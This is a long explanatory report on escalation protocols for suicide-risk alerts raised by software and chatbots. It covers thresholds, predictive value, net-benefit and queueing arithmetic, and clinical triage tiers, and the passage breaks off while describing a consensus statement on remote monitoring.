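# Escalation protocols for AI-flagged suicide and safety risk: alert thresholds, triage and timely response

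## From a risk signal to a human response

An escalation protocol is a set of written rules for what people do after software flags someone who may harm themselves or others. The rules specify who receives the flag, how soon that person must act, what they must do, and what happens if they cannot do it. Hospitals, schools, mental health apps and AI companies use such software. Most of the research concerns suicide, which kills more than 720,000 people a year worldwide.

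The software's output has no effect until someone sees it and can act on it. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed how hospitals put prediction models into daily use. They concluded that whether a score affects care depends largely on who sees it, when, on which screen and with what options. An organisation sets out these arrangements in its escalation protocol.

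### One flagged person, step by step

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes the whole procedure behind Sona, a mental health chatbot for adults, so an imagined user, a man who has had a bad fortnight, can serve as the example.

The chain starts with a risk signal, meaning anything a monitoring tool treats as a sign of possible harm, such as a health-record score, a questionnaire answer or a chat message. Sona collects chat messages and answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire whose last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself in the past two weeks. The man may never give a signal. He may skip the questionnaire, or answer "not at all" when that is untrue. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, estimate that roughly 50 to 60 percent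 of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour tell nobody about them.

Say he answers "several days", which scores 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. A threshold is the score or criterion above which a signal becomes an alert or moves to a higher level of response. Sona's threshold is 0, so his answer exceeds it. His answer might be handled differently in some American behavioural health clinics. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes clinics where clinicians normally go on to a full assessment when the answer is 2 or 3, so a patient who scores 1 can go without one unless something else worries the clinician.

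Conversations are screened differently. When a chat ends, a large language model processes the transcript and raises an alert if it finds evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. Earlier conversations provide context but cannot trigger an alert by themselves, so a person who gives only faint hints over several weeks could stay below the threshold.

A low threshold gives staff too many false alarms, while a high one misses people in danger. Some teams therefore agree on an alert budget, the number of alerts they can handle in a given period, before they set the threshold.

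Once the man's answer passes the threshold, Sona's software posts a message in the clinical team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This message is the alert, meaning a risk signal that has passed a threshold and gone to a person. At the same time, a pop-up gives him crisis lines to call and tells him that someone will be in touch. He can still be missed at this point if nobody is on shift. In the first phase of the study, users could fill in the questionnaire only on weekdays between 8 am and 7:30 pm, so that every alert would arrive while clinicians were working. After the team added conversation monitoring, some alerts came in at weekends, because people message a chatbot at any hour.

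Recipients can also ignore an alert. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore or rush through alerts when there are many and most are false. *Alert Fatigue*, a page from the US government's health care quality agency (AHRQ), describes how busy workers become desensitised and then ignore critical warnings along with trivial ones. The form of an alert also affects whether people notice it. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the recipient must answer or dismiss, while a non-interruptive alert only shows an icon or a list entry and is easier to overlook.

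Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors used "alert fatigue" to describe several different problems. Some never noticed the alert. Others skimmed it, assumed from memory that it did not apply, or clicked it away by habit. Others read it properly and found the effort exhausting. A dismissed alert is weak evidence of any of these problems because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out, the clinician may have had a good reason to dismiss it.

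Staff then triage alerts by urgency so that they handle the most serious first. At Sona, triage begins when a clinician takes the case and puts an "eyes" emoji on the message so that colleagues know someone has it. *Comprehensive artificial intelligence-assisted mental health program for university students in China (CAMPUS)* (2026) describes a programme in which staff promptly review each alert to decide whether the student needs contact the same day. Non-acute cases get a call within 24 hours and a safety assessment by a professional within 48. A student in danger whom staff wrongly classify as non-acute may wait two days for that assessment.

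A clinician now calls the man, who may not answer. If he doesn't, Sona's team emails him crisis resources and tries to reach him up to three more times over three days. In the second phase, the team also sent text messages. More flagged people drop out at this step than at any later one. In the first phase, clinicians reached 25 of the 81 people whose answers had raised an alert. Other protocols contact someone else sooner. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* (2025), a study of sexual and gender minority youth, staff notified a participant's emergency contact if they could not reach the participant by phone within two hours of trying.

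If the man answers, the clinician asks him a short set of questions. For some people, the last is whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. He can decline to answer, or deny everything. Depending on his answers, the clinician may refer him for treatment or write a safety plan with him, a short document listing his warning signs, coping steps and contacts. If he is in acute danger, the clinician tries to keep him on the line while a colleague reaches his emergency contact. The team can also arrange transport to an emergency department. If nobody can confirm that he is safe, the team can request a welfare check, a visit by police or crisis staff.

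Someone flagged as at risk may leave the call with a phone number and never use it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) draws on a model of how people get from distress to psychiatric care, in which some are lost at recognition, disclosure, referral or access. Cost and waiting lists stop some people, and fear of involuntary hospital admission keeps others from speaking. The paper contrasts giving someone only a hotline number with a "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects them to the next level of care. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2026) reported that a meeting in Geneva gave priority to warm handoffs and called for investment in the human services to which AI sends people.

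The last step is to record each contact attempt and its result, and Sona's software keeps prompting clinicians until they have done so. Without such a prompt, the next shift may not know there is someone to ring again.

### Who receives the alert, and what they can do

In a clinic, the alert appears in the patient's health record, often while the patient is in the room, so the clinician can assess, treat or refer them on the spot. REACH VET, a national programme run by the US Veterans Health Administration, sends names to a coordinator at each facility, who contacts each veteran's own clinicians so that they can review the veteran's care and reach out. Mental health apps such as Sona alert counsellors who can phone the user, but the alert systems have no link to outside medical records. School software that monitors pupils' devices typically alerts counsellors or administrators, who can talk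 to the pupil and call the family but do not provide treatment. In consumer AI, the message may go to a friend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user nominate someone to receive a brief notice without chat details, and that person can do little more than check in.

All five can have a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews a machine's flag before or while someone acts on it, but that person's job varies widely. ChatGPT's trained reviewers decide whether a notice goes out to the trusted contact. Sona's counsellors make the call themselves. They also have professional obligations. Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care with enforceable legal limits on when and how they must act.

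### Predicting risk over months, detecting danger now

According to Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, REACH VET's software runs once a month over two years of diagnoses, prescriptions, health care use and past suicidal behaviour, and estimates each patient's risk of suicide in the next 30 days. It does this whether or not anyone has raised a concern. The programme flags the top 0.1 percent of patients, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. That cut-off works much like an alert budget, because it fixes how many people staff must follow up, whatever their absolute risk.

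This kind of flag is a statistical estimate, which Stumbo and colleagues distinguish from clinical risk, the treating clinician's own judgement. The two overlap only in part. Some flagged patients deny any acute danger, perhaps because they have had suicidal thoughts for years and are already being treated for them. Other patients worry their clinician but are never flagged. A sensible response to a flag is to review the person's care and arrange an early appointment, over days or weeks. An emergency call would make little sense when nothing has happened that day.

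A message to a chatbot saying "I am going to do it tonight" describes the person's present intent, so the useful time for a response is short. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (2025) defines imminent risk as danger within hours or days. OpenAI aims to have a person review each notice to a trusted contact in under an hour. The smartphone study allowed staff 12 hours to phone participants who rated their urge to kill themselves "right now" at 9 or 10 out of 10.

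Questionnaires fall between the two. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so an answer given on Tuesday may describe the weekend before. A protocol that treats that answer as an emergency needs a follow-up question about the present.

Teismann and colleagues explain that, even for a good prediction model, narrowing the window from a month to a day produces many more false alarms for each correct one, because far fewer people die in the shorter period. They suggest describing how severe someone's suicidal thoughts and plans are now and matching care to that, much as doctors treat chest pain according to its severity without first working out who will die. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem. Most people who are severely suicidal today will not die soon, and some who do die will have seemed less severe.

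### How often a flag is right

The base rate is how common the harmful event is in the monitored group over a stated period. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Someone responding to an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are true cases. This value depends heavily on the base rate. When an event is rare, even an accurate tool will mostly flag people who would not have come to harm, because they far outnumber those who would.

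A false positive is a flag on a person who is not a true case. A missed event is harm to someone the tool did not flag. Studies define a true case differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Meerwijk and colleagues count suicide attempts and deaths in the following 30 days. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on sample conversations and counted those that clinical experts had judged to contain active suicidal thoughts. A near-perfect score on sample conversations means that the classifier recognises expressions of active suicidal thoughts, but it is not evidence about who will die.

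Accuracy figures also stop at the flag. If the man in the example never answers his phone, he still counts as a correct detection.

### Staff acted, staff reached the person, harm did not happen

Studies of these systems report success at three levels, which readers easily confuse. The lowest is staff action, such as opening an alert, claiming it or placing a call. The next is contact, in which someone speaks or writes to the person at risk. The highest is preventing an attempt or death that would otherwise have occurred.

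Sona's clinicians documented an outcome for every alert in both phases, but in neither phase did they reach more than half of the people flagged. Many of the people they missed kept using the app, and Glasner and colleagues rightly do not take this as a sign that they were safe.

A contact rate can also overstate the response to alerts if it counts only the patients staff tried to reach. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, followed REACH VET through each step, from the coordinator's acknowledgement to the veteran's reply. By the end of 2018, staff were reaching 71 percent of the veterans they tried to contact, but about 61 percent of all those flagged, because nobody had tried to contact some of them.

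Preventing harm is much harder to show. People tend to enter a top risk tier at a bad time, and many would have improved without a call, so a fall in attempts after the flag is by itself weak evidence that the call helped. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared flagged veterans with similar patients from before the programme began, and with patients just below the cut-off in both periods. The count of attempts is also uncertain because, as Stumbo and colleagues warn, health records can omit people who attempt suicide and never seek care.

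## The arithmetic of alert thresholds

An invented example shows how a rare event produces mostly false alarms and what they cost in staff time.

### Two thresholds in one group of clinics

A hypothetical group of mental health clinics has 100,000 visits a year. A suicide attempt follows 500 of those visits within 90 days, a base rate of 0.5 percent. Software scores every visit, and the managers must choose between two thresholds. Threshold A flags 5,000 visits, including 250 of the 500, though a correct flag does not necessarily prevent an attempt. Threshold B is stricter and flags 1,000 visits, including 100 of the 500.

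Sensitivity is the number of catches divided by 500, which is 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Positive predictive value is the number of catches divided by the number of flags, which is 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B. If a clinician spends 30 minutes assessing each flagged patient, A takes 2,500 staff hours a year and B takes 500.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Extra flags under A |
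|---|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Attempts caught | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| False positives | 4,750 | 900 | 3,850 |
| Positive predictive value | 5% | 10% | 3.75% |
| Staff hours | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Staff hours per attempt caught | 10 | 5 | 13.3 |

A flags every visit that B flags, so loosening the threshold from B to A adds 4,000 flags. Of these, 150 precede an attempt, a predictive value of only 3.75 percent. A manager who compared A's 5 percent with B's 10 percent would overestimate how often the added flags precede an attempt, because A's average includes the 1,000 higher-scoring visits that B also flags.

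Threshold A wrongly flags 4,750 of the 99,500 visits that no attempt followed. That is about 4.8 percent, or a specificity of about 95 percent, but A catches only 250 of the 500 attempts. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to catch the same 250 attempts with no more than 250 false positives, which requires a specificity of about 99.75 percent.

Researchers often express a tool's power as its positive likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases it flags. A flag multiplies the odds of the event by this ratio. Threshold A has a ratio of about 10.5, so a flag raises the odds of an attempt from 1:199 to about 1:19, which is again a 5 percent risk. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculated that raising a 1 percent risk to 10 percent takes a ratio of 11, and raising it to 50 percent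 takes a ratio of 99. They note that researchers rarely observe ratios that large in any area of epidemiology, so better software alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, so the invented threshold A is slightly better than the typical model. They calculated that a ratio of 10 would give a one-year predictive value of 0.1 percent for suicide in the general population, 4.8 percent for suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, and 66 percent for repeat self-harm among people already treated in hospital for self-harm. The predictive value is lower over a shorter period because fewer people harm themselves in that time. About 6.5 percent of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric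 facility, but only 2.1 percent do so in the first four weeks. With a ratio of 20, which is better than the pooled studies achieved, the predictive value would be 58 percent over the year and 30 percent over the four weeks.

The figure that studies most often report, the area under the curve (AUC), shows none of this. The AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, and it does not depend on how rare cases are. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for young people leaving a psychiatric ward with an AUC of 0.88 and a predictive value of 6 percent.

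In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) counted the alerts a suicide-attempt model would have raised across 1.4 million mental health visits in one year at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health system. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores, the positive predictive value was 6.4 percent and the median weekday had 162 alerts. The median fell to 14 alerts at the 99th percentile and 4 at the 99.5th. If each alert took half an hour to assess, these thresholds would require 81, 7 and 2 hours of assessment a day, respectively.

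When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, the median at the 95th percentile fell from 162 alerts a day to 2. The typical patient had 11 visits in the year, so most alerts were for patients the software had already had a chance to flag. A rule for repeat alerts can therefore change the workload more than a different threshold can. But ignoring all repeats would be dangerous, because a patient's risk may rise after the first visit.

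### Net benefit: how many wasted assessments is one catch worth?

Whether the clinics should spend 2,000 more hours to catch 150 more attempts depends on how they weigh a wasted assessment against a missed attempt. Net benefit puts both on one scale. Doctors in many fields use the same formula, and *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* applies it to liver cancer that returns after a transplant:

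Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of visits. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which staff judge an assessment worthwhile. At p = 2 percent, they accept up to 49 unnecessary assessments for each necessary one, so each false positive cancels 1/49 of a true positive. At p = 5 percent, they accept up to 19, so each false positive cancels 1/19.

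When p is 2 percent, threshold A yields 250 − 4,750/49, or about 153 net true positives per 100,000 visits. Threshold B yields 100 − 900/49, or about 82. The next table gives every result per 100,000 visits and adds the option of assessing the patient at every visit.

| Lowest risk worth assessing (p) | Threshold A | Threshold B | Assess everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 153 | 82 | −1,531 |
| 3.75% | 65 | 65 | −3,377 |
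| 5% | 0 | 53 | −4,737 |

A has the higher net benefit when p is 2 percent, and B does when p is 5 percent. They tie at 3.75 percent because that is the predictive value of the 4,000 extra flags. Adding those flags loses nothing if staff are willing to assess someone with a 3.75 percent risk, but it lowers net benefit if they would act only at a higher risk. A's net benefit is zero when p is 5 percent, its own predictive value, so the clinics would then do as well to assess nobody. Assessing everyone beats A only when p is below about 0.26 percent, the share of attempts among the visits that A leaves unflagged.

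If the software's scores are well calibrated, the managers can skip the comparison and set the threshold at p itself. Good calibration means, for example, that about 5 in 100 of the people scored at 5 percent go on to attempt suicide. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that their developers had assessed calibration for only 15. Where nobody has checked calibration, it is safer to count true and false positives at each candidate threshold, as in the example.

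The formula does not supply p, which is a judgement about harm, time and what the assessment leads to. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, tested values from 5 to 20 percent because these lie above the usual bleeding rate and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The values for suicide risk have to be much lower. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, a study of people on opioid agonist treatment for addiction, examined p from 0 to 0.6 percent for self-harm or suicide within 30 days. Screening everyone did as well as the model up to a p of 0.06 percent, and above that the model had the higher net benefit.

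Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that p should vary between patients as well as between services. A clinician might reasonably admit someone who lives alone to hospital at a lower level of risk than someone with a supportive family.

### Fixing the volume first

Net benefit does not account for staff capacity. With p at 2 percent, A has the higher net benefit, but it needs 2,500 hours of assessment, and a team with 500 hours will leave most of the alerts unanswered. An alert budget avoids this because the team first decides how many alerts it can assess, then sets the threshold that produces that number.

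In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose intensive care software that compares what doctors and nurses write about a patient with the monitor and laboratory results. In their example, a 20-bed unit that recalculates each patient's score six times a day produces 120 scores daily. If 5 percent of these led to an alert, staff would receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a predictive value of 20 percent, roughly five of the six would need no action. If staff will tolerate only two alerts a day, the threshold has to be set so that only the top 1.7 percent of scores (2 of 120) exceed it.

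The staff in this example also require at least one alert in three to call for action, which sets a minimum positive predictive value of 0.33. A tool that cannot reach that value within two alerts a day is not ready for the unit. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are illustrations and that an acceptable burden depends on staffing, the urgency of the event and whether the alert interrupts people. They want the team to set the alert budget before anyone trains the model, so that nobody can later choose a threshold that makes the model look good.

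Suppose the invented clinics have 250 working days a year. A budget of four alerts a day gives 1,000 a year, which is threshold B. A budget of twenty a day gives 5,000, which is threshold A. *Partial VOROS* (2025) states the same constraint formally, requiring that true positives plus false positives not exceed a fixed maximum. Within that limit, the best tool is the one that catches the most cases.

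Setting the threshold by budget leaves implicit a value judgement that choosing p would make explicit. By choosing four alerts a day, the managers decline to assess 4,000 visits with a 3.75 percent risk, and 150 attempts go unflagged. They may have no alternative this year, but assessing those visits would take 2,000 hours, about one full-time post, and a board can decide whether flagging 150 more attempts justifies hiring someone. It is also a mistake to treat the budget as a quota. If the clinics had 2,500 hours to spare but thought an assessment worthwhile only at a risk of 5 percent or more, filling the time with A's extra flags would do more harm than good by their own standard.

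Matching the number of flags to the number of places also goes wrong when some unflagged people ask for help too. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled services in which a flag makes a person more likely, but not certain, to request a place, and some unflagged people also request one. In their example, 100 people each have a 10 percent chance of asking unprompted, and a flag raises that to 60 percent. If the service has 40 places, flagging the top 40 people brings in only 30 requests and leaves ten places unused, so it should flag the top 60.

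Chan and colleagues show that a service with ten places does better to flag the 30 people with the highest risk scores. Simple matching would mean flagging nobody, because the ten people likely to ask unprompted would already fill the service. Flagging 30 people produces about 25 requests for the ten places, but more of them come from people at high risk, so the average risk score among those who get a place rises from 0.50 to 0.71. They assume that the service hands out places at random when it has too many requests, which a crisis team would try hard not to do, although the main result held when providers partly favoured high scorers.

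In a simulation using data from a sepsis warning system at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. When each model used its own best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 also did better than one with an AUC of 0.826, by up to 22.8 percent. A hospital that buys software based on its AUC and keeps the default threshold could therefore end up with both the less useful model and a poor threshold. These are simulated losses for sepsis care, and losses in suicide services may be larger or smaller.

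### Delay grows even if nobody tires

Limiting alert volume reduces delays as well as alert fatigue. Even a clinician who never skips an alert will fall behind, because alerts arrive irregularly and each one waits until the clinician has finished those ahead of it.

Suppose one clinician handles alerts in the order they arrive and spends an average of 30 minutes on each, which allows two an hour. At one alert an hour, the mean wait before an assessment begins is half an hour. At 1.8 alerts an hour, an 80 percent increase, the mean wait is nine times as long, at 4.5 hours, even though the clinician is still free a tenth of the time.

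These figures come from the simplest model in queueing theory. If alerts arrive at a rate of a per hour and the clinician can handle s per hour, the mean wait is a/(s × (s − a)). The wait rises steeply as a approaches s, because s − a is in the denominator. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses a version of the model with several doctors and finds that, near full capacity, a small change in working speed can change patients' waiting times disproportionately.

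The model rests on several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate.
- The time each assessment takes varies according to an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.
- There is one responder, who works continuously, takes alerts in order and never drops one.
- The system has been running long enough to settle, and the arrival rate stays below capacity.

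Real services don't meet any of these assumptions. If every assessment took exactly 30 minutes, the mean waits would halve, to 15 minutes and 2.25 hours. Bursts of alerts, which might follow a death in a school, would lengthen the waits. A service that closes at night starts each morning with a backlog, which the formula leaves out. These waits are therefore rough estimates, but waits climb steeply near full capacity under any realistic assumptions.

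Some people also wait much longer than the average. At one alert an hour, the mean wait is 30 minutes, but about 18 percent of people wait more than an hour. At 1.8 alerts an hour, 74 percent do. A team that promises to respond within an hour needs a lot of spare time to do so reliably.

Threshold B would send the clinics four alerts in an eight-hour day, and a single clinician could answer them with a mean wait of ten minutes. Threshold A would send twenty, more than the sixteen that one clinician can handle, so four would be left over on the first evening and the backlog would grow daily. With two clinicians sharing the queue, the mean wait would fall to about 19 minutes. Two clinicians on duty for eight hours a day supply 4,000 hours a year, while the assessments take only 2,500. A plan that counts only assessment time will understate the staff required, because a quick response depends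 on someone being free when the alert arrives. Clinicians can do other work between alerts if they can interrupt it.

Triage shortens the wait for the most urgent people by lengthening it for everyone else. If a tenth of the alerts go to the front of the queue for the clinician with 1.8 alerts an hour, those people wait about half an hour on average and everyone else waits nearly five hours. The overall mean is still 4.5 hours. A cautious team that marks too many alerts as urgent loses much of the benefit. If it marks half of them, the urgent ones wait 49 minutes on average and the rest wait more than eight hours.

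Radiology shows the same pattern. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models software that moves suspected strokes from a blocked artery to the front of a radiologist's list, ahead of patients with bleeding around the brain. At the setting that saves the stroke patients the most time, the bleeding patients' average wait increases by less than about 15 minutes. A looser setting puts more false positives at the front of the list, so the stroke patients save less time and the average delay for the bleeding patients grows to about 50 minutes.

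### What predictive value would pay for a phone call?

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated how accurate a suicide prediction tool would need to be for a US health system to use it cost-effectively. The study simulated the remaining lifetimes of adults with a primary care doctor. Patients the tool flagged as high risk had an extended appointment costing $76, followed by one of two interventions. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and, according to an earlier meta-analysis, cut suicide attempts by 17 percent. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, which cost $1,088 a year and cut attempts by 53 percent.

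Ross and colleagues counted a strategy as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year gained (a year of life in full health or its equivalent). At a specificity of 95 percent, the safety plan and calls met that standard if the tool's sensitivity was at least 17 percent, which corresponds to a predictive value of 0.8 percent for suicide attempts and 0.07 percent for suicide deaths. These two values describe the same threshold because about one attempt in eleven is fatal in the simulation. Therapy required a sensitivity of about 36 percent, with predictive values of 1.7 percent for attempts and 0.2 percent for deaths.

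A tool could be wrong about more than 99 of every 100 people it flags and still be worth paying for if the response is a cheap phone call. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds elsewhere in medicine. American guidelines recommend blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes a threshold between 0.6 and 2 percent.

With 95 percent specificity and 25 percent sensitivity, calls would lower the suicide rate only slightly, from 15.3 to about 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If a health system will pay $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year instead of $150,000, the tool would need 57 percent sensitivity for the calls to be cost-effective.

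The weakest input is the effect of the calls. The trials behind the 17 percent mostly enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and Ross and colleagues found no evidence on people whom software had flagged in an ordinary clinic. If the calls work half as well for that group, the required predictive value doubles to 1.6 percent. The simulation also assumes that 99.4 percent of patients accept the intervention, a figure from a military trial. At 50 percent acceptance, the required predictive value is about 1.2 percent, and Sona's clinicians reached fewer than a third of the people flagged in their first phase. These corrections raise the required predictive value but leave it well below the 5 percent of threshold A. Ross and colleagues recommended pilot projects and thought large-scale use would be premature.

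The required predictive value corresponds to p in the net benefit calculation, and 0.8 percent is a very low p. It would strongly favour A over B, and probably a still looser threshold over A. A health economist and the manager of a small crisis team can therefore reach opposite conclusions about where to set the same tool's threshold, because the economist assumes that money can buy more clinicians, while the manager has to cover this week's rota with existing staff.

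### Does a low predictive value rule these tools out?

This objection predates machine learning. In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported on 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He had rated 803 of them as high risk, and 30 of those men died by suicide over five years, a false positive rate of 96.3 percent among those he flagged. Another 37 suicides occurred among the men he had rated as lower risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue in *Pokorny's complaint* that later work has not changed these basic limits. In their view, a service cannot justify imposing a harmful or restrictive intervention on flagged patients when the great majority would not have died by suicide, nor withholding a harmless and effective one from low-risk patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. They conclude that services should stop sorting patients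 by risk and give all of them an adequate standard of care.

Spittal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about newer software. They consider the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommend that everyone a hospital treats for self-harm receive a needs assessment and proven aftercare. In reply to the cost-effectiveness study, they argue that a threshold strict enough to give 95 percent specificity directs help to a small group and may miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves.

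Seyedsalehi and Fazel think this kind of criticism treats predictive value as a property of the tool, when it depends on the chosen threshold. A predictive value of 5 percent may be acceptable if the follow-up does no harm and has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. They would judge a tool by its net benefit, by economic modelling and ultimately by trials that measure patient outcomes. They accept that false positives can cause alarm fatigue.

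The reply about missed cases is strong against a service that uses the score to ration care, but weaker where the score only adds an assessment to care that everyone already receives. In that case the 250 people whom threshold A misses are no worse off than before, unless clinicians take the absence of a flag as reassurance or move time away from unflagged patients. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment reassures people falsely, and the queueing example shows how unflagged patients could lose clinicians' time.

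Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides have different patients in mind. Of 1,000 people in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, about 160 will harm themselves again. A tool with the pooled accuracy that Spittal and colleagues report, 46 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, would catch about 74 of them and flag 42 others. With p at 2 percent, its net benefit would be about 73 true positives. Offering help to all 1,000 would have a net benefit of about 143, so universal aftercare does better even by the measure that defenders of prediction prefer. Among the 100,000 clinic visits, at the same p, assessing everyone would have a net benefit of −1,531 and take 50,000 hours. A service that wants to offer more than ordinary care in that setting has to choose who receives it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that without a model the choice rests on clinicians'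 subjective judgement alone, and studies that compare a tool with treating nobody do not measure how well that judgement performs.

The two camps disagree less about coercive responses than their rhetoric suggests. Nielssen and colleagues hold that an estimated risk can never by itself justify detaining someone, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument for accepting a low predictive value applies only where being flagged does little harm. A phone call may be worth making at a risk of 1 or 2 percent. Sending police to someone's home can frighten or endanger them, and if a service would do so only at a risk of 20 percent or more, neither threshold in the example is nearly strict enough. Under threshold B, nine in ten of the people police visited would have made no attempt in the following 90 days.

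## What written escalation protocols require

A threshold determines whom the software flags, but a police visit requires more evidence than a phone call. Written protocols therefore sort flagged people into tiers and assign a response to each. Most use a few short questionnaires to sort people, then add rules for who acts, how fast, and what they do when the person does not answer.

Nearly all of these requirements rest on expert judgement. Researchers have validated some of the questionnaires, but Glasner and colleagues note that research on crisis-response procedures for mental health chatbots is still limited. Newer projects won't fill the gap soon. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert system for emergency departments in Catalonia, built on records of almost three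 million visits. Clinicians, caregivers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts will help define its thresholds and response pathways. The project will end with a prototype not yet used in live care, so it cannot show whether those pathways help patients.

### From a questionnaire answer to a tier

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 is usually the first screen. It asks about thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of hurting oneself in a single question, so someone who self-injures without wanting to die and someone with a suicide plan can give the same answer. A protocol can do little with a positive answer except require follow-up questions.

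The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which researchers have validated among medical patients, begin with four yes-or-no questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A yes to any of the four is a positive screen and leads to a fifth question, about thoughts of killing oneself right now. The screen is "acute positive" if the answer to the fifth is yes and "non-acute positive" if it is no. Because the screen asks about attempts at any time in a person's life, someone who made one attempt twenty years ago and has been well since is a non-acute positive.

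After a positive ASQ, a clinician uses the Brief Suicide Safety Assessment (BSSA), a short structured interview, to judge whether the person is in growing danger. The clinician asks, among other things, how often the person has suicidal thoughts, whether they have a plan, and who can support them. The clinician then decides whether the person needs an emergency evaluation, a referral or no further action, and often makes a safety plan with them.

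The short version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale has six questions, which ask about a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, a method, intent, a plan and suicidal behaviour, in that order. Services commonly treat a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts alone as low risk, a method without intent as moderate risk, and intent, a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months as high risk.

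| Result | Usual response |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9 item 9 above the service's cut-off | Ask the ASQ or Columbia questions |
| ASQ negative | Nothing further, unless the clinician is worried |
| ASQ non-acute positive | BSSA, then a safety plan and referral as needed |
| ASQ acute positive | Stay with the person and arrange an emergency evaluation |
| Columbia low | Mental health referral |
| Columbia moderate | Prompt assessment by a mental health professional |
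| Columbia high | Immediate safety precautions and psychiatric evaluation |

The Columbia rows describe common hospital practice, and each organisation sets its own responses.

A statistical flag can also be part of this sequence. In the trial that Stumbo and colleagues describe, clinicians are supposed to give the Columbia scale to any flagged patient, even one who skipped item 9 or answered "not at all". After that, the flag does not affect treatment, partly because patients and clinicians had worried that a risk score might lead to coercion.

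These tiers describe what someone reports now. They are not probabilities, so they don't provide the kind of predictive value calculated in the previous section. They are also designed for a clinician who is in the room. Hospital staff can keep an acute-positive patient in sight, but a chatbot company's clinician can only reach the person by phone.

### What experts on remote monitoring agreed

The closest thing to a common standard for handling suicide risk in people at a distance is a statement written for researchers. Some studies send questions to participants' phones several times a day, so the team may learn at 2 am that someone wants to die. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) draws on the views of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, legal experts and people who had been suicidal. Of 29 people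 invited, 24 completed an anonymous survey, 27 attended a day-long meeting and 21 answered a revised survey. The organisers counted 70 percent as agreement and 80 percent as strong agreement.

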